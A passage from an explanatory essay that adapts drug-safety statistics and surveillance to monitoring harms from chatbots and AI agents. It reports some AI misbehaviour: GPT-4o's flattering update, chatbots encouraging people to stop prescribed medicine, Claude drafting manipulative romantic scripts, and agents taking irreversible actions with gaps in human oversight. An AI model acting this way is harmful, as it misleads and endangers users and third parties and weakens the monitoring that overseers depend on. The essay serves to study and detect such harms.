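ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20/980) / (200/98,800) ≈ 10.1

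The two are close because the event makes up a small share of the reports in both rows.

A third measure, the information component (IC), comes from Bayesian statistics. It compares the number of reports with the number, E, that would be expected if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The event accounts for 220 of the 100,000 reports, so 1,000 reports about the drug should include about 2.2:

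E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 2.2

IC = log₂(a / E) = log₂(20/2.2) ≈ 3.2

An IC of 0 means that the count is exactly as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling.

Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. If an analyst expects 0.05 reports and receives one, the observed count is 20 times the expected count, which looks more alarming than the main example. Many analysts therefore add 0.5 to both numbers, which hardly affects large counts but pulls small ones towards 0. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, uses this version along with a formula for the lower end of the 95% interval:

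IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 · (a + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 · (a + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For the 20 reports, the IC becomes 2.9, with a lower limit of 2.2. For the single report, the IC is 1.4, with a lower limit of −2.3, so it would not be flagged.

Cutroneo and colleagues list the most common screening criteria, and the example meets all of them:

| Measure | Usual criterion for a flag | Result in the example |
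| --- | --- | --- |
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 9.9, chi-square about 138 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports | 10.1, interval 6.3 to 16.0 |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 2.2 |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance alone would tend to produce.

The choice of measure matters less than the choice of threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises research by PROTECT, a European consortium, which concluded that regulators can choose a measure mainly for its convenience. A lower threshold finds problems earlier but gives staff more flags to investigate.

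### Why a high ratio is neither a risk nor proof of cause

The ratio of 9.9 in the example would be the same whether 10,000 people or 10 million had taken the drug, because the table doesn't include the number of users. The 20 cases would mean a rate of 1 in 500 among 10,000 users, but 1 in 500,000 among 10 million.

The ratio can also change when the event is just as common as before. Suppose nausea accounts for half of the drug's other reports, and doctors stop reporting it because it is already well known. The other reports then fall from 980 to 490, and the PRR rises from 9.9 to 19.4.

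Even when a drug has a real excess of reports of some harm, the drug may not be the cause. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs can collect many reports of pancreatitis without causing any. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the condition being treated also raises the risk of the harm. A drug can also seem to cause a harm that comes from another drug patients take with it. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure medicine, which can seem to cause low blood sugar because many patients who take them also take diabetes drugs.

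Disproportionality ratios have correlated moderately at best with the risks that proper follow-up studies later found. Yet according to Cutroneo and colleagues, a review of 100 randomly chosen studies found that many overstated the causal link, or used the ratios to recommend treatments and rank drugs by safety. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a 14-item checklist for publishing these analyses, which 34 specialists agreed on in response to such problems.

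### Missing reports, publicity and masking

Most suspected reactions never reach a database. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a 94% under-reporting rate from a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%.

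To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second source of data, collected by actively looking for every case. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold of two eye medicines with the reactions found in an active study per 10,000 daily doses used. A chatbot company could similarly compare the number of complaints about a behaviour with the number of conversations in which a classifier finds it.

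Under-reporting distorts the ratios only if it is uneven. If doctors reported 6% of everything, all four cells of the table would shrink by the same factor and the ratios would not change. But publicity can make doctors report some combinations more readily than others. Suppose the drug has no effect on the event, and 2 of its 1,000 reports would normally mention that event. If a news story makes doctors ten times as likely to report the combination, the database will have 20 such reports among 1,018, and the PRR will be 9.7, almost the same as in the original example.

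Publicity about one drug can also affect reports about related drugs. After the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, reports of the same type of muscle damage increased for other statins. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies found that publicity is less of a problem for signal detection than people once thought. An analyst can also check for this effect by calculating the ratio separately before and after the news.

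Masking works in the opposite direction. Suppose another drug is well known for causing the event and adds 3,000 reports of it to the bottom row of the table. The event now makes up 3.1% of reports about other drugs, and the PRR for the drug of interest falls from 9.9 to 0.6. The drug of interest is no longer flagged, even though its own reports haven't changed. Removing the well-known drug from the comparison restores the flag.

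Important masking may be fairly rare in practice. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that it is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events with few reports. In that study, methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports about the drugs compared, enough to distort the comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis against all reports about children, methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so masking probably didn't explain the lack of one.

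### Why heart attacks were hard to see

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack. Many people who took it were older and had arthritis, and some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack therefore had little reason to suspect the painkiller or file a report.

Reports would have been hard to interpret even if doctors had filed them. A drug with 10,000 reports might normally have 200 about heart attacks. If the drug raised the number of heart attacks by half, and doctors reported the additional ones as often as the rest, there would be 300. The PRR would be about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 2. A criterion based on the confidence interval would flag the excess, but reviewers could not tell which 100 of the 300 ordinary-looking heart attacks the drug had caused. The patients' age could also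 explain an excess of that size.

A rare reaction is much easier to detect. If the same drug would normally have one report of toxic epidermal necrolysis but gets 50, the ratio of actual to expected reports is about 50. Doctors also tend to suspect a medicine when they see this condition, because medicines are its usual cause.

The decisive evidence about rofecoxib came from trials. In 2000, a trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib than among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial, APPROVe, removed that explanation by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. Of 1,287 people who took rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 who took the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people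 had taken it.

Most diffuse harms from chatbots would resemble heart attacks more than toxic epidermal necrolysis, because people also quarrel with their partners, lose touch with friends and make bad decisions when no chatbot is involved. If the woman who asked about gaslighting leaves her partner, her friends will probably blame the relationship. Some delusions are closer to the rare reaction, because a person who says a chatbot revealed their cosmic mission has identified the possible cause.

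### Active surveillance

Active surveillance searches everyone's records for harm, whether or not anyone has suspected a drug. The FDA's main programme of this kind, Sentinel, grew out of a law Congress passed in 2007, three years after the withdrawal of Vioxx. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. They run analysis programs sent by the FDA and return mostly summary results. The FDA can therefore find out how many people started a drug, how long they took it and how many later went to hospital with a heart attack, without collecting all the records in one place.

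These data supply the missing denominator. Suppose 10,000 people start one painkiller and 10,000 similar people start another, and over the following year 150 of the first group and 100 of the second have heart attacks. The rate ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 1.9. Because both groups needed a painkiller, arthritis is less likely to explain the difference. The analyst can also calculate the absolute difference, 50 extra heart attacks per 10,000 people, which a database of reports can't provide.

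In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues published a study of rofecoxib that used this approach with records from the health organisation Kaiser Permanente. The odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug.

Surveillance can also continue as new records arrive, provided that the analyst uses a sequential test to limit false alarms. In one version, the analyst compares the number of events observed so far, n, with the number expected, μ, and calculates a score whenever n is larger:

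score = n · ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

With 30 heart attacks where 20 were expected, the score is 2.2. If the excess continues and the count reaches 60 where 40 were expected, the score rises to 4.3. The analyst sets the alarm level in advance, based on how long the monitoring will last. If that level were 4, only the second check would trigger an investigation.

Health records also have gaps. PROTECT found them potentially useful for detecting signals but limited in size and in which drugs and diagnoses they cover, and experts still had to review the signals found in them. The records contain only what people bring to a doctor, so they seldom capture loneliness and never capture a friendship that ended on a chatbot's advice.

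### Medicines and chatbots compared

| | Report database | Health records | Chatbot provider's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number exposed | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Details of the exposure | Drug and dose, as the reporter gives them | Prescriptions | Full text of each conversation |
| Outcome | Suspected reaction | Diagnoses and hospital visits | Seldom recorded |
| Usual comparison | Reports about other drugs | People taking a similar drug | Other versions or other users |
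| Analyst | Regulators, manufacturers and outside researchers | Regulators and researchers | Mostly the provider |

A drug regulator that receives a report knows that somebody became ill but has to guess how many others took the drug safely. Regulators use disproportionality statistics because they lack that number. A chatbot provider can count its conversations, so it has little need for these statistics when it analyses them. It can also read the chatbot's replies, but it does not learn whether the user was better off afterwards. It needs data on outcomes, which is why OpenAI and MIT had to use questionnaires.

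The provider's denominator also covers only its own product. If the woman asks two chatbots about her partner, each company sees only part of her exposure. Pharmacists can sometimes check a patient's other prescriptions, but no chatbot company can look up a user's conversations with a competitor's model.

The most common objection to comparing AI with medicines is that AI is less stable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a drug has a stable and well-defined chemical composition, while an AI system changes over time and depends on its context. A tablet sold this year contains the same active ingredient as one sold ten years ago, so reports about both can count towards the same total. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, by contrast, was available for less than a week. Two people using the same version can also get quite different replies, since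 each reply depends on what the user has written.

The paper doesn't rule out causal evaluation. Researchers can show that a drug works without understanding its mechanism, and the same is true of AI. But instability makes it harder to design studies and to apply their results to the next version. At a minimum, each report or conversation needs to include the exact model version, much as a drug report includes a batch number. Balendran and colleagues include version details in their proposed medical AI incident reports.

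After a suspected reaction, a doctor may hesitate to give a patient the drug again because it could cause serious harm, but a developer can safely replay the same messages to the old and new models as often as necessary. Balendran and colleagues recommend such reproducibility tests, and also removing parts of a system one at a time to find the part responsible. These tests establish what caused a reply, but not how it affected the person. Withdrawing a model is a kind of dechallenge for all its users at once, though someone the old model convinced of a conspiracy may still believe in it afterward.

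Dose is harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug, which can be measured in milligrams. Chatbot use can be counted in minutes, messages or days, but none of these measures is equivalent across topics. Ten messages about a spreadsheet are hardly the same exposure as ten messages about whether the user's family is plotting against them. A finding that harm rises with dose is also weaker evidence of cause for a chatbot than for a prescription drug, because people decide for themselves how long to talk to a chatbot, whereas doctors usually set the dose of the drug.

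An analyst studying a painkiller can compare its users with people who took a different painkiller for the same complaint, but people who confide in a chatbot have no obvious comparison group. People who confide in friends instead have support that the chatbot users may lack, and people who confide in no one may be in a worse state or have nothing to confide. Comparing users of two versions of a model avoids this problem, but it can't show whether both versions are harmful.

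Chatbot harms have no equivalent of MedDRA, the standard terminology for coding drug reactions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the field has not yet developed standard classifications for incidents. OpenAI counts users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic graded conversations for their potential to distort beliefs, so nobody can combine their figures or use them to compare the companies. Some popular labels also imply a cause before anyone has investigated it. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, objects to the term "AI-induced psychosis" because it is too narrow and implies a causal link that the evidence does not support. A neutral code would record the delusion and the chatbot use separately, just as a drug report records the reaction and the suspected drug separately.

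Drug companies monitor their own products, but regulators keep separate databases, and outsiders can check some of the work. Anyone can download the coded fields of the FDA's reports and recalculate a ratio, although the written accounts of patients' cases are not public and researchers may have to request them. Outsiders cannot recalculate OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users, because OpenAI holds the messages, wrote the definitions and ran the classifiers.

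### A ratio between two model versions

A provider could still use the two-by-two table for complaints. Suppose users file 1,000 complaints about a new version of a chatbot, and in 20 of them the user reports that it encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. Earlier versions received 99,000 complaints, including 200 of this kind. These numbers match the drug example, so the PRR is again 9.9.

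Unlike a drug regulator, the provider can check this against actual use. If the new version handled 2 million conversations and the earlier ones 198 million, the rates are:

New version: 20 / 2,000,000 = 10 per million

Earlier versions: 200 / 198,000,000 ≈ 1.01 per million

The ratio of the rates is also 9.9, and the provider has good reason to worry. But if the new version had handled 20 million conversations, its rate would be 1 per million and the ratio would be 0.99. Complaints about medicine would be about as common as before, and the PRR would be high only because users complained much less about everything else. That could easily happen with a version that flatters people, so the provider should calculate both ratios.

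Even with a denominator, a ratio of complaints depends on who complains. A version that praises people for stopping their medicine may get few complaints from them. It would be better to run one classifier on all the conversations and compare how often it finds the behaviour in each version. If it finds the behaviour in 600 of 10 million conversations with the new version and 400 of 10 million with the old one, the rate ratio is 1.5.

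Factors other than the model could produce that 1.5. Early users of a new version, or people who pay for it, may differ from other users. If both versions remain available, people who want emotional support may prefer one of them, a chatbot equivalent of confounding by indication. A company may also automatically send some conversations to a particular model. Standardising by subject would remove part of the difference, and randomly assigning users to versions would remove all of these causes.

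Publicity can affect even a count of conversations. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, found that some posts about GPT-4o's sycophancy came from people who were deliberately testing it with joke or dangerous prompts. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot tells people to stop taking their medicine, thousands of readers may ask it whether they should. A classifier would then find more cases, although few of those readers were considering stopping. Publicity changes how often people report exposures to medicines, but with chatbots it can also create new exposures.

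### Proposals to copy the system

Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues develop the idea by working through each part of pharmacovigilance. They would let patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers report an "adverse AI-system reaction", and would standardise how hospitals describe their data and models. Each system would also come with a document listing its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency. Drug labels already use fixed terms for frequency, such as "common" for a reaction in at least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10 patients.

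Calculating such frequencies requires denominators and confirmed outcomes. The drug scale uses "rare" for rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Applying that term to the conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality (0.076%) would be misleading, because the figure counts conversations with a potential for harm, whereas the drug scale describes patients who had a reaction.

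Dai and colleagues base their proposal partly on VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, and the scheme's operators would look for patterns across reports. Analysts used VAERS to show that the risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. Early case reports had suggested only that it was common overall, and Dai and colleagues argue that routine analysis by age and sex could have confirmed the concentration sooner. Similarly, a chatbot that does little harm on average might still do a great deal of harm to teenagers.

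They distinguish their scheme, which collects conversations that somebody found troubling, from Clio, which draws on all conversations. Reports can also include information that no single conversation contains. In one of their sample reports, a person says a chatbot has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". A relative may notice a change that the user does not, and can say how the user is doing outside the chat.

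No public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, as far as Dai and colleagues know. Social media have partly filled the gap, but problems that make good posts get more attention there. GPT-4o's flattery after an update was funny, easy to demonstrate and visible to nearly everyone, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit accounts of people developing spiritual delusions over weeks of use led to no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest one reason may be that Reddit and magazine articles present such accounts as individual stories, while reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same complaint about the flattery. They acknowledge that the delusions were also a harder problem, since restoring an earlier model would not have solved it.

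Researchers who count published cases have the same difficulty. A survey of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) drew on academic databases, news media and technology journalism because its authors knew of no systematic monitoring. Such a collection can show what kinds of harm occur, but the number of cases in it depends on what journalists find interesting. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, consumers and families could report adverse events, as they can for drugs. A register would depend less on news coverage, but under-reporting and publicity would still affect it.

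Deciding what people must report is also difficult. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) warn that broad or vague requirements would discourage reporting or flood the system with poor reports. They would start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and accept voluntary reports of lesser harms. That seems practical, but it would leave diffuse harms almost entirely to voluntary reporting, which misses most cases in medicine.

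Other proposals try to track a type of harm over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would label each type by its phase, from rare emergence through rapid expansion to an endemic state, much as epidemiologists do with a disease. The paper acknowledges that accurate monitoring depends on better information about exposure. Only the companies know how much use has grown. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that there are still no agreed methods for analysing incident data over time and no validated methods for monitoring AI after release.

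Harm reports and conversation records would be most useful together. Suppose twenty families report that a chatbot told a relative to stop taking an antipsychotic drug. Reviewers could read the conversations with permission, as they read the case descriptions in drug reports, and define what went wrong. The provider could then count such replies across all its conversations, divide by total use, and compare the rates for different model versions. The reports would include some outcomes, but neither source would show how many of the people who received such a reply actually stopped taking the drug, so someone would still have to ask a sample of them.

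This approach works only if somebody suspects the chatbot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that the companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and users may be no better able to. If a chatbot makes people slightly less willing to apologise, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest it can, they will mostly feel that they were right and won't file a report.

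Finding such an effect would take a system closer to Sentinel, one that records exposure and outcome for the same people whether or not anyone suspects a harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes part of this for healthcare. Its system, MedLog, would record each use of an AI model in medical care so that epidemiologists could study long-term effects on quality and safety, including whether clinicians rely on the models too much. Hospitals are a good place to start because they already record what happens to their patients, whereas nobody keeps comparable records for people who talk to chatbots at home.

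## Harms that conversation records do not show

Even a perfect classifier that read every conversation a company analyses would miss some harms. The relevant conversation may have taken place on an account the company excludes from its analysis, or on a computer it cannot access. The user may lose a skill or a friend without ever writing about it. The harm may also fall on somebody who has never used a chatbot.

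### Use that is missing from the data

Clio's published results cover people with Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues left out the plans that Anthropic sells to organisations and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. If a company built a companionship app on the API, its users might be much lonelier than the average Claude.ai user, but none of their conversations would appear in the published clusters.

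Anthropic sees somewhat more than it publishes, because authorised staff also run Clio on part of the API traffic for safety investigations. These runs still exclude some accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep.

Tamkin and colleagues do not report what share of Claude's total use these exclusions remove. Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of how much a study of ordinary chat can miss. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, a tool that carries out programming and office tasks for users. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the text, measured in tokens, that Codex and ChatGPT generated for individual users, and 63.3% for users with business accounts. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex at all, so counting users would make the gap look trivial.

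How much the missing use matters depends on how different it is. If a share s of all conversations is in the data, the overall rate of a marker is

R = s · r_in + (1 − s) · r_out

where r_in is the rate in the conversations analysed and r_out is the rate in the rest. Suppose half of all conversations are in the data and 0.1% of them show the marker. If the other half is mostly office work with a rate of 0.02%, the overall rate is 0.06%. If the other half includes many companionship apps and has a rate of 1%, the overall rate is 0.55%, about nine times as high. A larger sample of the first half would not narrow this range at all.

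No company has records of conversations with models that people run on their own computers. Someone could download an open model, instruct it never to disagree and talk to it every night for a year without creating any record of those conversations outside their home.

Studies of heavy use can also miss people who divide their use among providers. If three companies each studied people who had at least 20 conversations a month with their chatbot, none would include someone who had 30 conversations a month split evenly among the three. Tamkin and colleagues describe a similar gap in detecting misuse, in which someone with bad intentions spreads a task over requests to different models.

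### Skills that people lose

When a student pastes a maths problem into a chatbot, gets the right answer and says thank you, the record shows a success. It does not show whether the student could solve a similar problem alone a month later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the missing quantity as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what a person can do without help at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without help after a period of using AI. Usage records contain the task and the result, but neither K₀ nor K₁. Nor would Sharma and colleagues have counted most losses of this kind, which their definition of disempowerment leaves out.

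In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a loss in data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. If students were handing their work to chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

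In 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, the relative time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% over the eleven quarters after the release. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about ten years old).

To find out whether students had also learned less, the researchers used a placement test that determines which maths course new college students can take. Some students sit it under supervision and others at home. The table shows the change in word problems relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters.

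| | At home | Under supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per question | Down 11.6% | No detectable change |
| Odds of a correct answer | Up 85% | Down 25% |

The bottom row uses only questions assigned at random, because the test otherwise adapts its questions to how well a student is doing. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a group's share of correct answers from 60% to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 6,698 supervised answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

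Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use plausibly explains the whole pattern. The improvement at home is hard to explain any other way, but it mainly shows that students got help during the test. The decline under supervision could have a separate cause. For example, students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted might read less well, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The two kinds of question did follow parallel trends before ChatGPT's release, but those data begin only in mid-2020. The researchers also could not observe AI use directly, and their data on study time and on test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

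Randomised trials provide stronger evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. In the first experiment, people who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

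That 17-point gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass this check by asking it. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the assistant group. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an ability test that everyone took before the assistant was introduced. The scores were then 71% and 77%, a gap of 6 points that was still statistically significant.

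A provider that judged people's skill by their successful chatbot sessions would overestimate how well they do without help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. Their results with help overestimated how well they would do alone.

These findings do not establish that chatbots are making people in general less capable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that worse results right after a short session do not by themselves amount to a lasting loss of skill. One trial in Fan's review found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had asked for explanations, but they chose how to use the assistant,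 so asking for explanations may not have caused their larger gains. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about the whole population in either direction, because the studies that establish cause are small and the large datasets mostly don't measure learning.

### Regrets, lost friends and other people

The woman who asked about gaslighting might leave her partner in March and learn in September that he had been working late to pay off a debt. She would have little reason to tell the chatbot, and by then the provider might have deleted the original conversation. If she mentioned it, it would probably be in a new chat. Sharma and colleagues could look for regret only within a single transcript, so they would not have connected the new chat to the original one.

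Chatbot use can end a friendship without leaving clear evidence in the provider's records. If a man stops answering a friend's messages because he would rather talk to a chatbot, the friend may eventually give up. The records might show that the man has somewhat more conversations in the evening, but a new job or a month of rain could cause the same increase.

A chatbot can also harm people who never used it, such as a user's friend or partner. They can't click thumbs-down, and the analysis doesn't count them as exposed. In one cluster that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying and tactics for psychological manipulation. The researchers assessed whether such scripts led users to act against their own values, so a user who was happy to manipulate someone would not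 count as harmed. The people who received the messages do not appear in the results.

### Writing and opinions that grow more alike

Some harms do not happen to any particular person. Imagine a large group of applicants writing essays about what shaped them, with each of ten themes equally popular. If we pick two essays at random, there is a 90% chance that their themes differ. Now everyone gets advice from the same chatbot, which tends to suggest overcoming an injury. Six in ten applicants accept the suggestion, and the rest choose as before. The injury theme now appears in 64% of essays and each of the others in 4%, so the chance that two essays differ is

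1 − (0.64² + 9 × 0.04²) ≈ 58%

Every applicant may have received sensible advice and written a better essay, but the essays as a group are less varied. A reviewer who read the conversations one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the loss of variety shows only when the essays are compared.

Researchers usually measure this loss with embeddings, the same numerical representations of meaning that Clio uses for clustering. They calculate the average distance between all pairs of texts:

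D = average of [1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)] over all pairs i < j

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so D falls towards 0 as the texts become more alike. The texts must come from the same task, since a shift from poems to cover letters would also lower D. A provider could calculate D for the drafts its model writes, but it would not know what people would have written without the model, or how much they edited the drafts before sending them.

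Controlled studies fairly consistently find this narrowing, and *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several of them. For example, readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more than unaided ones did. In another set of studies, human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

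The comparison with essays by GPT-4 is weak evidence about people who use a chatbot for help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviewed compared purely human text with purely AI text. People edit the AI's text, which restores some of the variety. In the writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), many AI drafts opened similarly, for example with the narrator waking up somewhere, but diversity rose steadily as participants revised. An analyst who measured only the first drafts in the conversation records would therefore overstate the loss of variety.

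Using different chatbots may not help much either. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models that different providers released over about three years. On a task that asks for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. These results are for models' answers, not people's, but they suggest that applicants who consult rival chatbots may increasingly get similar advice.

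Opinions could converge in a similar way. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 7, with an average of 4, and a chatbot's balanced answers move everyone halfway towards 4. The spread of opinion halves but the average stays the same, so an analyst who compared only averages would see no effect. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that models favour dominant styles of language and reasoning, and warn that heavy reliance on the same few models could standardise how people think. The experiments above support this concern for texts and ideas, but they did not measure whether people's opinions converge.

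Whether a narrower range is harmful also depends on the subject. Few people would mind if everyone's tax forms became more alike, but a scientific field whose members all pursue the same ideas may miss better ones.

### When there is nobody left to compare with

To measure any of these effects, researchers need people who don't use AI, and they are becoming harder to find. Codex use is already nearly universal at OpenAI, so the non-users in any comparison there would be a few unusual employees.

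A control group can also exist in name only. If a share u₁ of the treatment group and a share u₀ of the control group use AI, the difference a study observes is roughly

(u₁ − u₀) × true effect

Suppose AI use lowers test scores by 10 points. If everyone in the treatment group uses AI and nobody in the control group does, the study will find a difference of 10 points. If 60% of the control group also uses AI, the study will find a difference of 4 points and need about six times as many participants to detect the effect. Liu and colleagues asked their control group not to use AI, but participants in an online study can easily ignore that request.

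The ALEKS researchers compared types of problem so that they didn't need a group of non-users, but this method may stop working. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between their two types "a moving target", since newer models can read images and operate a browser. Once a model can solve the graph problems too, both types will be exposed. The gap between them could then shrink, which might make it look as though students had recovered.

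People who avoid AI are still affected by it. They read colleagues' AI-drafted emails and may pick up the same phrases, so comparing them with users would understate how much everyone's writing has changed. Archives from before 2022 can provide a baseline. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), for example, examines 44 years of papers from one computing conference. But writing also changes for other reasons, and there is no such archive for skills that nobody tested at the time.

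### Agents leave long records with few human words

An agent is a model that uses tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Its records are long but contain little from the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions on average in response to each. Many of the signs that analysts look for in ordinary chats, such as regret or pushback, depend on what users write, so analysts can find much less in four short prompts.

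Suppose someone tells an agent to keep their evenings free for a work project, and over two months the agent declines 30 invitations from friends. The record would contain one instruction and 30 calendar entries in which the agent followed it correctly. Nothing in them would cause a classifier trained on conversations to flag a problem.

If the agent belonged to another company and used Claude through the API, Anthropic could not connect the 30 refusals to one another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a model. The company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to analyze each call separately. The sample also gives the most weight to jobs that need many calls, and the results leave out patterns involving only a few customers.

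Claude classified 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible. Anthropic could not tell whether these actions were real. An order to sell cryptocurrency might have gone through or been part of a simulation, and the company believes many apparent data thefts were tests. Claude also judged that a person was involved in 73% of calls, but manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People may therefore have overseen fewer calls than that, although they may also have reviewed the work later, outside the records.

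Within Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A long silence from the user may therefore mean trust, neglect or careful watching, and the text alone doesn't show which.

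These records also do not show what happened to the work. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic could not tell whether people used the code or threw it away. It also excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". Code repositories can fill part of this gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code remained in the final saved version. Some of the discarded code was presumably faulty, but programmers also discard many of their own drafts.

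Conversation records miss more harm as people hand over more work. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person a full day rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model made these estimates from the requests of a small sample of people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The estimates do not cover business accounts, where Codex does a much larger share of the work.

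### What outside sources can add

Anyone can read public collections of conversations, but the people in them are not typical users. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains more attempts to test what a model will refuse. People who know strangers may read their chats are also less likely to ask about their marriages. These collections are useful for checking whether a classifier works, but not for estimating how common a harm is.

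Volunteers can donate their chats with several companies' models and with a model on their own computer, then answer questions about their lives. No provider can collect all of this. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, a weakness shared by the delusion logs and the Character.AI survey described earlier.

Incident databases and public complaints, like drug-safety databases, miss harms that nobody reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected accounts of agents' failures from eight Reddit forums, several of them for programmers. The paper acknowledges the sampling bias and does not try to estimate prevalence. It uses the posts to identify the kinds of failure that occur, and a varied collection is enough for that purpose. Such a collection would probably include a deleted file but not a gradual loss of skill.

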